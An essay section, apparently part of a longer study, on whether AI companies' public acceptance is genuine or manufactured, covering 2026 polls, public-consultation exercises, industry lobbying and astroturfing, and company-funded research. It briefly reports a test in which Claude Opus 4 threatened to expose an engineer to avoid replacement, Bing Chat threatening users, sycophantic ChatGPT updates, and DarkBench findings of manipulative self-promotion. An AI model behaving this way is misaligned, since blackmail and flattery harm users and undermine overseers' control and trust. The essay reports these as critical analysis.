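Deception voids consent when it concerns something that matters to the decision. A patient who agrees to an operation after the surgeon hides its risks has not authorised it, but the consent would stand if the surgeon had lied only about his hobbies. Similarly, a smoker who relied on the companies' false assurances did not agree to run the real risk. The case is less clear for a smoker who believed the same assurances but would have smoked anyway, because the lie didn't change what he did, but he still didn't know what he was agreeing to.

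Consent theories and Williams's principle can conflict over honest mistakes. If Kehoe was sincere, he did not deceive the drivers who relied on his research, and a consent theorist would have to decide whether ignorance alone can void an agreement. Under Williams's broader principle, the question is whether the industry's control of research produced the drivers' confidence, which Kehoe's sincerity would not settle. The driver in 1950 is an easier case for consent theories, however, because nobody asked him to agree to anything except a price.

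Some philosophers think that acceptance never confers authority. A utilitarian might say that an institution is entitled to decide if its decisions do more good than anyone else's would. A firefighter who orders people out of a burning building does not need their approval, and she would not lose her authority if they trusted her only because of a flattering film about firefighters. On this view, the cigarette campaign matters to what the companies were entitled to do only as evidence of the harm they caused. A company that made excellent decisions could be entitled to make them even after a campaign of lies, although the lies would still be wrong. Many people will find this hard to accept because they want a say in who decides for them, even when the decisions are good.

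Williams's position lies between these two. As Hall explains, Williams thought a state's justification has to make sense to a substantial number of the people it rules, though he did not require everyone's consent.

### What each view needs to know

To apply Williams's principle to a company, one needs to know what story the company told, whether people believed it, whether the company's power was the basic cause of their belief, and what other grounds they had for it. Even for cigarettes, nobody can say how much of the public's belief the companies caused. Aytac's revision would require evidence that the company used its power on the people it reassured. It would help to know whether the company hid something it knew or made the same mistake as the public.

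A consent theorist would need to know whether people had agreed to anything beyond a purchase, and what the company had hidden from them when they agreed. Someone who thinks acceptance never confers authority could ignore this evidence and ask whom the company's decisions helped or harmed, and whether anyone else would have decided better.

Often nobody can establish why millions of people came to accept a product. Under Williams's principle and consent theories, whether their acceptance confers authority then depends on who has the burden of proof. If critics have to prove that a company manufactured the public's acceptance, the company benefits from every gap in the record, including gaps it created. Williams's demand puts the burden on those who claim authority, so a company that cited public acceptance as its mandate would have to show that people had been able to find out the truth about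 its product and had accepted its decisions knowing it.

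## Does the public accept AI and the values its makers give it?

A company can't draw authority from public acceptance of its AI if the public hasn't accepted it. Americans use AI heavily, but polls in 2026 found more disapproval than approval. There is much less evidence on whether people accept the values built into an assistant, and even less on whether they think its maker is entitled to choose those values.

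### What Americans tell pollsters

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults how AI would affect society over the next 20 years. Forty per cent expected a negative effect and 16 per cent a positive one (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Two months later Marquette Law School (2026) found that 70 per cent of adults thought the development of AI was bad for society.

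The February and April results differ because all of Marquette's respondents judged AI's effects to be either good or bad overall, whereas 44 per cent of Pew's said the good and bad effects would be equal or that they weren't sure, and not because opinion had collapsed.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys to see how much the way people are asked about AI affects their answers. He used only surveys that chose people at random, because online polls that anyone can join may be badly biased. The share of positive answers depended heavily on the options offered. Only 9 per cent answered positively when Pew and Gallup offered a middle option, but 42 per cent did in an Ipsos poll without one. Negative answers still outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

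The table includes three of those surveys: Pew's from June, the one in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), and the Ipsos poll in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). It also includes Pew's February survey, Marquette's poll and two polls of registered voters, one by NBC News (reported in Fortune, 2026) and one in Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*. A dash means that the pollster offered no middle answer or that the poll's report leaves it out.

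| Question, with month in 2026 | Negative (%) | In between (%) | Positive (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life (June) | 52 | 37 | 9 | Roser |
| Effect on society over 20 years (February) | 40 | 31 | 16 | Gottfried and colleagues |
| More harm or more good (May) | 39 | 52 | 9 | Gallup |
| View of AI (February–March) | 46 | – | 26 | Fortune |
| Opinion of AI (April) | 54 | – | 43 | Fox News |
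| AI's development bad or good for society (April) | 70 | – | 30 | Marquette Law School |
| AI bad or good for society (October) | 57 | – | 42 | ABC News |

Americans have become more negative about AI, though not steadily. In 2021, when Pew first asked, in slightly different words, whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI, the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one. By June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. But Gallup found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent. Among adults under 30, that share rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2026. Younger adults are also much more likely than older ones to use ChatGPT, so unfamiliarity can't explain their dislike.

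People judge AI less harshly when they think about their own lives. In the Ipsos poll, 50 per cent said AI was good for them personally and 49 per cent said it was bad. The difference need not be a mistake, since an accountant may find that AI saves her an hour a day and still expect it to put many other people out of work.

Job losses are one of the public's main worries about AI. Gallup found that 79 per cent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over ten years, and 71 per cent told Pew that AI would make their personal information less secure. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, including 35 per cent who were "somewhat concerned". Roser's conclusion that most Americans believe there is such a risk does not necessarily follow, because people can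 be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely. When Ipsos asked how large the risk of human extinction was, 33 per cent called it high.

People who worry about AI do not necessarily want to get rid of it. According to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent of Americans thought so in October, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow development, not stop it. In the NBC poll, 57 per cent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but only 46 per cent had a negative view of it (Political Wire's *Most Voters Are Wary of AI* (2026)), so some of the 57 per cent must not have viewed AI negatively.

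Hardly any of these worries concern the values companies choose for their AI. Someone afraid of losing a job to AI may have no complaint about how ChatGPT handles a political question. With approval so low, companies can't cite it as evidence that people accept those values, but it doesn't show that people reject them either.

### Users who disapprove

About half of American adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, and about a quarter used them every day. Pew's figure for ChatGPT alone rose from 18 per cent in 2023 to 44 per cent in 2026, although a change in the question makes the most recent increase less certain. In a statement released with the February survey results, Pew's Jeffrey Gottfried said people "may use it, but they're still highly skeptical of it" (quoted in The Next Web, 2026).

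Many people who use AI disapprove of it. In Marquette's April poll, 61 per cent of adults said they had used an AI app in the past month, and 60 per cent of those users called AI a bad thing for society. So about 37 per cent of all adults were recent users who thought AI was bad for society, and about 24 per cent were recent users who thought it was good. Among people who had not used it, 85 per cent called it bad. Using AI may reassure people, or those who dislike it may avoid it.

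Meta has a similar problem. In the same poll, 69 per cent of adults had used Facebook in the past week, and 59 per cent of Facebook's users had an unfavourable opinion of Meta.

Users are more positive about what chatbots do for them. In Pew's February survey, 30 per cent of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5 per cent said chatbots hurt it. Only half of adults used chatbots, so about six in ten users must have found them helpful. Nearly as many said chatbots helped keep them informed.

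People also rely on chatbots' answers. Forty-two per cent of adults use chatbots to search for information, and 20 per cent use them to get medical advice. People who ask for medical advice presumably give the answer some weight, though the survey doesn't show whether they check it with a doctor. This is the best evidence in the polls that people accept more than the presence of AI on their phones. But it is mostly evidence that they find chatbots useful and trust them on facts. Only 10 per cent use chatbots for emotional support or advice, where the values a chatbot's makers give it would matter more.

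Americans thus view AI differently from how they viewed cigarettes in 1950. Most already thought smoking was harmful in some way, but even in early 1954 only about four in ten believed it was a cause of lung cancer. Americans today tell pollsters that AI may do great damage, less than four years after ChatGPT became available to most of them.

AI's position is closer to that of social media in 2020, when most Americans thought the platforms had a bad effect on the country but kept using them. Social media companies had been popular for some years before that, whereas concern about AI was already more common than excitement in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

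The three precedents are a warning to companies and the public that approval may later reverse. In the United States, AI has little public approval to lose. This weakens the comparison, but it also leaves companies without broad approval to cite as the source of their authority. They would have to rely instead on how many people use their products, or on narrower signs that users like the answers.

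### How far American polls apply elsewhere

OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If 44 per cent of American adults use ChatGPT, they number roughly 120 million, about a tenth of that total. Most of the people whose acceptance OpenAI might claim live outside the United States.

In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. Across those countries, a median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited, 16 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 42 per cent felt both equally. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, where 50 per cent were more concerned than excited, compared with only 16 per cent in South Korea. Concern was more common than excitement in most countries, but the gap was seldom as wide as in the United States.

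Ipsos included China, which Pew did not, when it asked in 2024 whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Eighty-three per cent agreed in China and 80 per cent in Indonesia, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Sampling may explain part of this gap, because Ipsos surveys people online, and its respondents in poorer countries are more urban and better educated than the population. But sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points.

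A company could more plausibly claim public approval of AI in Indonesia than in the United States. But many Indonesians who welcome AI products may disagree with the values on religion or family life that a California company gives its assistant, and a survey question about AI's benefits and drawbacks wouldn't reveal that.

### Whose moral views should ChatGPT reflect?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks ChatGPT should take its moral outlook from its users. In September 2025 the broadcaster Tucker Carlson suggested to him that the assumptions Altman grew up with would spread to billions of people. Altman answered that ChatGPT should try to reflect the "collective moral view of that user base", and a moment later called this a "weighted average or whatever of humanity's moral view" (The Singju Post, 2025). He saw his job as making sure that OpenAI accurately reflected the preferences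 of its users for now, and eventually those of humanity. Fortune (2025) left out "or whatever" when it quoted him, which makes the idea sound more like a worked-out method than it did in conversation.

When Carlson asked who had made the decisions in the Model Spec, Altman said that OpenAI had consulted hundreds of moral philosophers and "at the end we had to make some decisions". He said people should hold him accountable, because he or the board could overrule the staff who work on the model's behaviour, but he did not say that users had authorised OpenAI to decide.

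If ChatGPT's values matched its users' moral views, that would be a reason to think they suited those users. But OpenAI would still have chosen to base the values on users' views, and it would have to decide whose views to count and how to combine them. An average of current users' views would leave out people who stopped using ChatGPT because they disliked its answers.

Moral views are also hard to average. If 55 per cent of users want an assistant to write a cruel joke on request and 45 per cent want it to refuse, there is no halfway answer. Carlson raised a similar case when he asked whether Altman would be comfortable with an AI that opposed gay marriage, as he said most Africans do. Altman replied that the AI should not tell users who have a problem with gay people that they are wrong or immoral. This is a rule of tolerance that someone at OpenAI had to choose, rather than an average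 of users' views. It satisfies neither users who want ChatGPT to condemn such opinions nor those who want it to endorse them.

The standard becomes circular if ChatGPT changes what its users think. Suppose it gives the same gentle answer about eating meat to hundreds of millions of people, and after five years more of them agree with it. Surveys would then show that ChatGPT reflected their views better than before, even though OpenAI had not listened to them more closely. Altman told Carlson that he loses the most sleep over very small decisions about how the model behaves, because so many people talk to it.

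In its account of the Model Spec, OpenAI makes a bolder claim than Altman did. It says it is investing in ways to collect public feedback, including a programme called collective alignment, "to help keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and how its behaviour is shaped. Whether collective alignment gives the public any control depends on how it works.

### Asking the public to help write the rules

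In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers kept statements that had broad support and turned them into a "public constitution". About half of its ideas overlapped with those in the constitution Anthropic's staff had written. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one small model on each document. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle from this exercise,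 about respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial model, Claude.

The public therefore did influence Claude, but only slightly, and Anthropic decided how much. The method also favours uncontroversial rules. Polis found two groups of participants with different outlooks, and statements they disagreed on could not easily get into the public constitution. Agreement that an AI should be honest gives a company little guidance on the questions that divide people, which are the ones where it most needs some authority to act.

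OpenAI's 2025 survey was more international but gave participants less room to raise their own subjects. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, living in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States. They did not read the Model Spec. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 made-up requests on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings.

To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had one of its own reasoning models rank the same answers according to the document. On average, participants agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

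The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks that people agree with the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec is open to interpretation and that OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. The model may therefore have agreed with participants partly because it had learned what people tend to like, regardless of the Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would test this. If it still matched people 75 per cent of the time, the Spec would account for very little of the agreement.

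OpenAI then looked for changes that would bring the Spec closer to the participants' views. A reasoning model searched for patterns in the disagreements and proposed new wording, and a researcher also read the responses and did the same. For example, the researcher noticed that people would want the assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated search missed this.

Company staff reviewed the proposals and adopted some, postponed others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. They considered risks that a participant judging one answer at a time would not have thought about, such as whether a permissive rule would let someone manipulate people on a large scale. Such risks are a good reason not to follow a survey blindly. But OpenAI also said that public input was less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, and least likely to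 change OpenAI's own platform-level rules. It did not show participants the final proposals to check whether it had understood their views.

In a later post about the same data, OpenAI describes another limit of its survey. Participants could write their own criteria for a good answer, but only the person who wrote a criterion saw and rated it, so one that most people would have supported could look like one person's opinion. In Anthropic's exercise, a participant could propose a rule and find out that 800 other people supported it.

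OpenAI openly calls the work an early experiment, says one of its main goals was to make how it shapes its models more legitimate, and warns that a process with so many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy". OpenAI ran a consultation. Governments also consult the public, and this often improves their decisions, but taking part does not mean agreeing that the government has the right to decide.

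### How firm are these opinions?

Most people have spent little time thinking about how an AI should behave, so their first answers may change. Deliberative polling, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, is meant to measure such changes. Researchers survey a representative sample, give participants balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey.

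In 2023, Meta worked with Stanford University to bring together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. By the end, most participants were willing to let chatbots act in humanlike ways and draw on earlier conversations, as long as users were informed. A yes-or-no question about humanlike chatbots would not have revealed that condition.

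The more opinion shifts after people deliberate, the less weight their first answers deserve. If 60 per cent of a sample approve of a rule beforehand and 35 per cent approve after a weekend of discussion, a company that cited the 60 per cent would be relying on an opinion that many of them gave up after learning more. A small shift is harder to interpret. The total can stay at 60 per cent while a fifth of the participants switch to approval and another fifth switch away from it, and people may also keep their views because the briefing taught them nothing new. Meta, the sponsor, sells chatbots and so had an interest in the result, though Stanford's involvement gave some protection against a slanted briefing.

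Ordinary polls suggest that general opinions about AI are only partly settled. Negative views have outnumbered positive ones whatever the question, a sign of some stability. But in Pew's and Gallup's 2026 polls, 31 to 52 per cent of respondents chose the middle answer, and Gallup's figures moved by eight or nine points in each direction within three years.

Better-informed people might also be more favourable to AI. In 2024, according to The Next Web, 56 per cent of AI experts told Pew that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. This gap doesn't show that the public would agree with the experts if it knew what they know, because people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to go into the field, and many who work in it stand to gain from its success.

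### Who do people think should decide?

Pollsters seldom ask who should decide what an AI assistant will refuse or favour, or whether people know that companies now decide this. The closest questions they ask are about trust. In Pew's February survey, 59 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024. Gallup found that 27 per cent trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, though its question covered all businesses that use AI, not only those that build it.

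The Quinnipiac poll of September 2026 found that 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, which suggests that the public is not content to let the companies judge their own work. But supporting safety standards doesn't necessarily mean supporting rules about how an AI answers moral or political questions. Someone could want outside inspectors to check whether an AI helps people build weapons, and still think OpenAI should decide how its AI talks about abortion, much as a newspaper chooses its own editorial line.

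Companies might reply that the public trusts the government even less. In the Pew survey, 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Democrats had become much more doubtful since 2024 and Republicans somewhat less so, which suggests that many people were judging whoever held office. Pew found more confidence in other countries, where a little over half of people in the median country trusted their own government to regulate AI. Distrust of the government may explain why an American would rather leave a decision to OpenAI, but none of these questions offered that choice.

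Distrusting a company is also different from denying its right to decide. A person can think that a restaurant has poor taste and still think it is entitled to write its own menu. To find out whether people think an AI company has that right, a pollster would have to tell them that the company writes the rules, describe some choices on which people disagree, and ask who should make them, naming realistic alternatives such as a regulator, a citizens' panel or each user. Existing polls show that many people find AI products useful and rely on their answers, and OpenAI's survey adds some evidence that people like many of the answers the Spec recommends. But pollsters have mostly not asked who should make the choices, and a company would need answers to that question to support a claim that the public had accepted its right to decide.

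## Are AI companies manufacturing acceptance?

Most Americans have a negative view of AI, and the people who build and finance it are spending heavily to protect it. Much of the money pays for open advertising and election campaigns, but some has gone to influencers and to vendors running fake social media accounts. AI companies also pay for much of the research on their own products, as the cigarette and lead companies did. They differ from both industries in that their product talks to its customers and several of their leaders say publicly that it could be catastrophic.

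### Leading the Future and Build American AI

Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), began work in August 2025. According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, which owns part of OpenAI, gave a combined $50 million. The group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and has campaigned for a national standard that would override state laws.

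The tech-funded super PAC is trying to elect friendly legislators, and most of its advertisements do not try to make anyone like AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes a strategy borrowed from the cryptocurrency industry, in which the group talks about whatever moves voters, such as immigration, and may not mention AI at all. A voter who responds to an advertisement about immigration has not accepted AI by doing so. The group spent $8 million helping to defeat Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI safety law, in a congressional primary. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that a rival group, Public First, spent $15 million supporting him.

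Build American AI, a non-profit tied to Leading the Future, addresses the public directly and does not have to name its donors. In February 2026 it was promoting a list of 500,000 supporters. Its director, Nathan Leamer, said that leading the world in AI was "deeply appealing to the American public", as Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026) reported. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* then reported, based on Google's and Meta's records, that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000, or about a dollar per name, on advertisements that asked people for their contact details to help America "beat China".

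The people on the list appear to be real, but it is hard to tell what they support. Some of the advertisements said that Congress "must act now", which could attract people who want stricter AI regulation. Yet the group drafted a letter for supporters to send, asking legislators to clear away unnecessary regulations.

The group's other methods were less open. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. According to the newsletter Obsolete, she found out because someone offered her money to take part. An employee of one agency told her the aim was to shift public debate subtly. In its statement *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology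 companies, says the influencers did not disclose the payments and that the campaign sought out "left-of-center" influencers.

Shortly before Lorenz's article, a watchdog called the Midas Project found that a contractor for Build American AI was using AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the contract. In June, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor had been running anonymous accounts on X. Lorenz and the Midas Project had linked the group to two accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear AI, while "John Doomer" pretended to be one of them and posted a picture of an assault rifle. Someone who saw the John Doomer account might have decided that AI's critics were dangerous, without knowing that their opponents'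 contractor was behind it.

These methods meet the test for manufactured acceptance because they would work just as well however dangerous AI was, and because they corrupt the sources people use to check what a company tells them. They resemble the letters that Meta's consultants placed in local newspapers to turn readers against TikTok. It is not fully clear who was responsible, since the group blames vendors for some of what was done. The influencer campaign was also about China rather than whether AI is safe, so a viewer it persuaded might want America to build AI faster and still be afraid of it.

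### What OpenAI says about its part

OpenAI tried to distance itself from Leading the Future on 1 June, when its *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) said that the company did not direct the group and had not donated to any super PAC, and that the Brockmans had given in a personal capacity. It added that political groups should not use "tactics like astroturfing", meaning campaigns disguised as spontaneous public support. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, OpenAI employees had pressed for a statement at a tense meeting in May with Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs.

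A month before the statement, Leamer had texted a Transformer reporter that four entities were funding his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the corporate funders "all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company has ever given money to either group. OpenAI acknowledges that Lehane gave advice when the super PAC was starting, but says he is no longer involved.

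Leamer may have been speaking loosely about Brockman, whose donation could have reached Build American AI through Leading the Future. Outsiders can't check, because the non-profit keeps its donors private. Whether the money came from OpenAI or from individuals matters less to the argument than to OpenAI's reputation, because Brockman and Andreessen stand to profit from the company's success either way. The Brockmans later dropped a plan to give another $25 million, after OpenAI's staff strongly objected.

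### Advertising under the companies' own names

The AI companies' television advertising dwarfs the influencer payments. Marketing Brew (2026) published estimates from the measurement firm iSpot, in millions of dollars.

| Company | 1 January to 20 April 2026 | All of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google (AI products) | 81.7 | 190.5 |
| OpenAI | 64.9 | 65.5 |
| Meta | 64.2 | 65.7 |
| Microsoft | 34.4 | 61.1 |
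| Anthropic | 21.1 | 16.5 |

Some of these advertisements give viewers very little information. In July, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg launched what *‘Call us whatever the hell you want’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) calls an "AI optimism blitz". The campaign's film includes the complaint that some people "will have you believe AI will make us less connected", according to Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026). It shows a crowd walking, people smiling and a couple dancing, but hardly any sign of what Meta's AI can do, according to Engadget's *Meta's pro-AI ad campaign is conspicuously light on AI*. The film gives viewers no reason to think AI is safe, but they know that Meta made it.

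Companies have also advertised the data centres that AI needs, which many towns oppose. The New York Times' *Meta Campaigns to Change Opinions on Data Centers* (2026) reported that Meta spent more than $6 million on television advertisements in Washington and state capitals, including one about the benefits to Altoona, Iowa. In August, Build American AI announced its own campaign, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It had about $50 million, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

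AI companies attack one another in public, whereas the cigarette companies had agreed not to attack one another over health. During the 2026 Super Bowl, Anthropic ran several satirical ads mocking chatbots that slip advertising into their advice. OpenAI was then preparing to put ads in ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's ads dishonest. Goldman (2026) treats the ads as part of a noisy contest between the two companies over how the public sees them. Viewers at least heard one company criticise another's product, although neither company has an incentive to persuade people to do without chatbots.

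None of this has made AI popular. Marketing Brew reports that viewers reacted badly to the AI advertisements at the Super Bowl, and two-thirds of voters in NBC's November exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Opinion might have been worse without the advertising, but nobody has measured that.

### Who pays for research on AI?

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compare technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They use the history of tobacco to identify four things a company can gain by funding research: it can look socially responsible, influence universities' decisions, influence which questions scientists ask, and find academics who will be useful to it. They then look for signs of each among technology companies, and argue that these companies spent more on AI ethics as public opinion turned against them.

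One study found many ties between large technology companies and academic AI research. NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, hosted a series of workshops on ethics and fairness between 2015 and 2019. All but one had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for a large technology company, and the exception featured the heads of AI at big banks. Google sponsored a leading conference on technology's social effects in each of its first three years. Hiscott quotes the study's figures for a handful of prestigious universities, where 88 per cent of AI faculty and 97 per cent of those working on ethics had at some point taken money from a large technology company or worked for one.

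Because the figures count ties "at some point," a professor who worked at Microsoft ten years ago counts the same as one whose whole laboratory depends on Google. The figures also can't show whether the money changed anyone's conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that the companies intend to influence academics, since it took litigation to reveal what the tobacco companies intended. They claim that money distorts research whatever the donor intends. They also admit that they chose tobacco partly because readers already find its research funding repellent, which is a reason to be careful with the comparison.

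The tobacco industry's research council paid for a great deal of science but avoided research on the effects of smoking. AI companies do study the dangers of AI, and Hiscott says they carry out a large fraction of all safety research. Robert Kehoe's laboratory is a closer precedent, because the industry that sold lead was also the main source of knowledge about it. Outsiders are better placed now than they were in Kehoe's time, because anyone with an account can question ChatGPT and publish the answers. But only OpenAI can see how it trained the model or what hundreds of millions of people ask it.

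*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines what happens when policymakers insist on strong evidence before they act. If companies hold much of the evidence and publish only some of it, that demand favours the companies. The paper compares the demand to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' calls for more research, which they used to put off regulation. Kehoe and Yandell Henderson had the same argument about the burden of proof in 1925.

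Their main example of a conflict of interest is an article by 17 academics calling for "science- and evidence-based" AI policy. Five of them, including a vice president of AI research at Meta and founders of several AI companies, had commercial positions that the article did not list. The academics later added a note saying that some had unlisted affiliations and that all were expressing personal views, but still did not name the companies.

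This was poor practice, but not comparable to a doubt campaign. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as an ally of industry, and plenty of people ask because the evidence about AI's future dangers is thin. They mostly propose rules that would produce more evidence, such as requirements to document and report risks. Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous could support these too. A company that asked for more evidence while opposing such rules would look much more like the cigarette makers.

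### Findings that companies shaped or kept back

A few reports describe companies influencing what their own researchers publish. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which a manager told Google scientists to "strike a positive tone". According to the original news report in 2020, the manager added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish work on the harm AI might do to the economy. One of its economists, Tom Cunningham, had left, complaining of pressure on the team to act as an advocate for the company. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should work on solutions to such problems as well as publish research about them.

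Other complaints are about what companies don't disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft limited the length of conversations, saying that very long ones could confuse the model, but Casper and colleagues object that it never published a report on the decisions that had led to this behaviour. Hiscott mentions reports that Meta submitted a specially tuned model to a public ranking and released a different one. Meta described the submitted model as an experimental version.

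The companies have also published findings that reflect badly on them. In 2025 Anthropic reported a test that placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it information that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, the model threatened to expose him in 84 per cent of runs. Later that year OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The cigarette companies never volunteered anything comparable. But OpenAI released its figure two months after the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company, and a company that publishes some bad results may be withholding worse ones.

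Lawsuits may eventually show whether AI companies have manufactured acceptance. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that more than 20 were pending against OpenAI by June 2026. On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue the company, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to mass shootings and suicides. Stan adds that courts have refused to let chatbot makers rely on Section 230, the law that has protected social media platforms. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death of a 16-year-old ChatGPT user. It says that he broke its rules for using ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

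The claims in these lawsuits are allegations, and a company can design a chatbot badly without deceiving anyone. The suits are relevant to acceptance mainly because they may make internal company documents public, as the tobacco suits did.

### A product that can persuade

Unlike cigarettes, which could make smokers dependent but couldn't flatter them, chatbots can tell users that they are right about everything, and users tend to like it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT's model that flattered users so much that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI explained that the update had made more use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Early tests had suggested that users liked the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off.

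*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading AI models endorsed what users had done about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did, even when a user described deceiving someone. The paper also reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either tended to agree with them or did not. Those who talked to the agreeable chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more eager to use it again, by roughly a tenth.

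This comes closer to manufactured acceptance than any advertisement does, because flattery wins trust whether or not the advice deserves it. A company need not intend this. If it trains a model to earn high ratings, and people rate flattery highly, the model will learn to flatter. However, participants were trusting one chatbot more after a short conversation, which is very different from approving of AI or of the company behind it. OpenAI's retreat also shows that flattery can embarrass a company once users notice it.

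Chatbots can also change political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect on opinion by as much as 51 per cent, enough to turn an 8-point shift in opinion into one of about 12 points. Telling a model how to argue increased its effect by as much as 27 per cent. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the techniques that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

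The study suggests that a company could probably change some minds by having its chatbot argue for AI, but it doesn't show that any company has done so. *DarkBench* (Kran et al., 2025) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral with 660 prompts designed to bring out six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including favouring the maker's own products. Some models did favour them. The researchers conclude that companies designed these models to do so, but the answers alone can't establish that, since a model may recommend its maker's chatbot because its training data included a lot of text about that chatbot.

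None of these studies was designed to measure whether using a chatbot changes what people think of AI in general, or of a company's right to choose the chatbot's values. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to different assistants for several months and surveying them before and after.

### Why would a company warn people about its own product?

Leaders of AI companies have publicly warned about the dangers of AI, which would be a strange way to put the public at ease. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority". Some executives have also called for slower development. The cigarette makers, by contrast, said in January 1954 that they believed their products were not injurious to health.

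Kayser-Bril thinks warnings about extinction benefit AI companies. In 2023 politicians were discussing harms that had already happened, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Talk of extinction made those harms seem small and suggested that only the companies could control what they had made. He notes that Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new models that March but did not observe one. Musk registered his own AI company, xAI, the same month. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the companies' language about extinction and praising voluntary rules. According to Kayser-Bril, she later pushed to weaken the Act.

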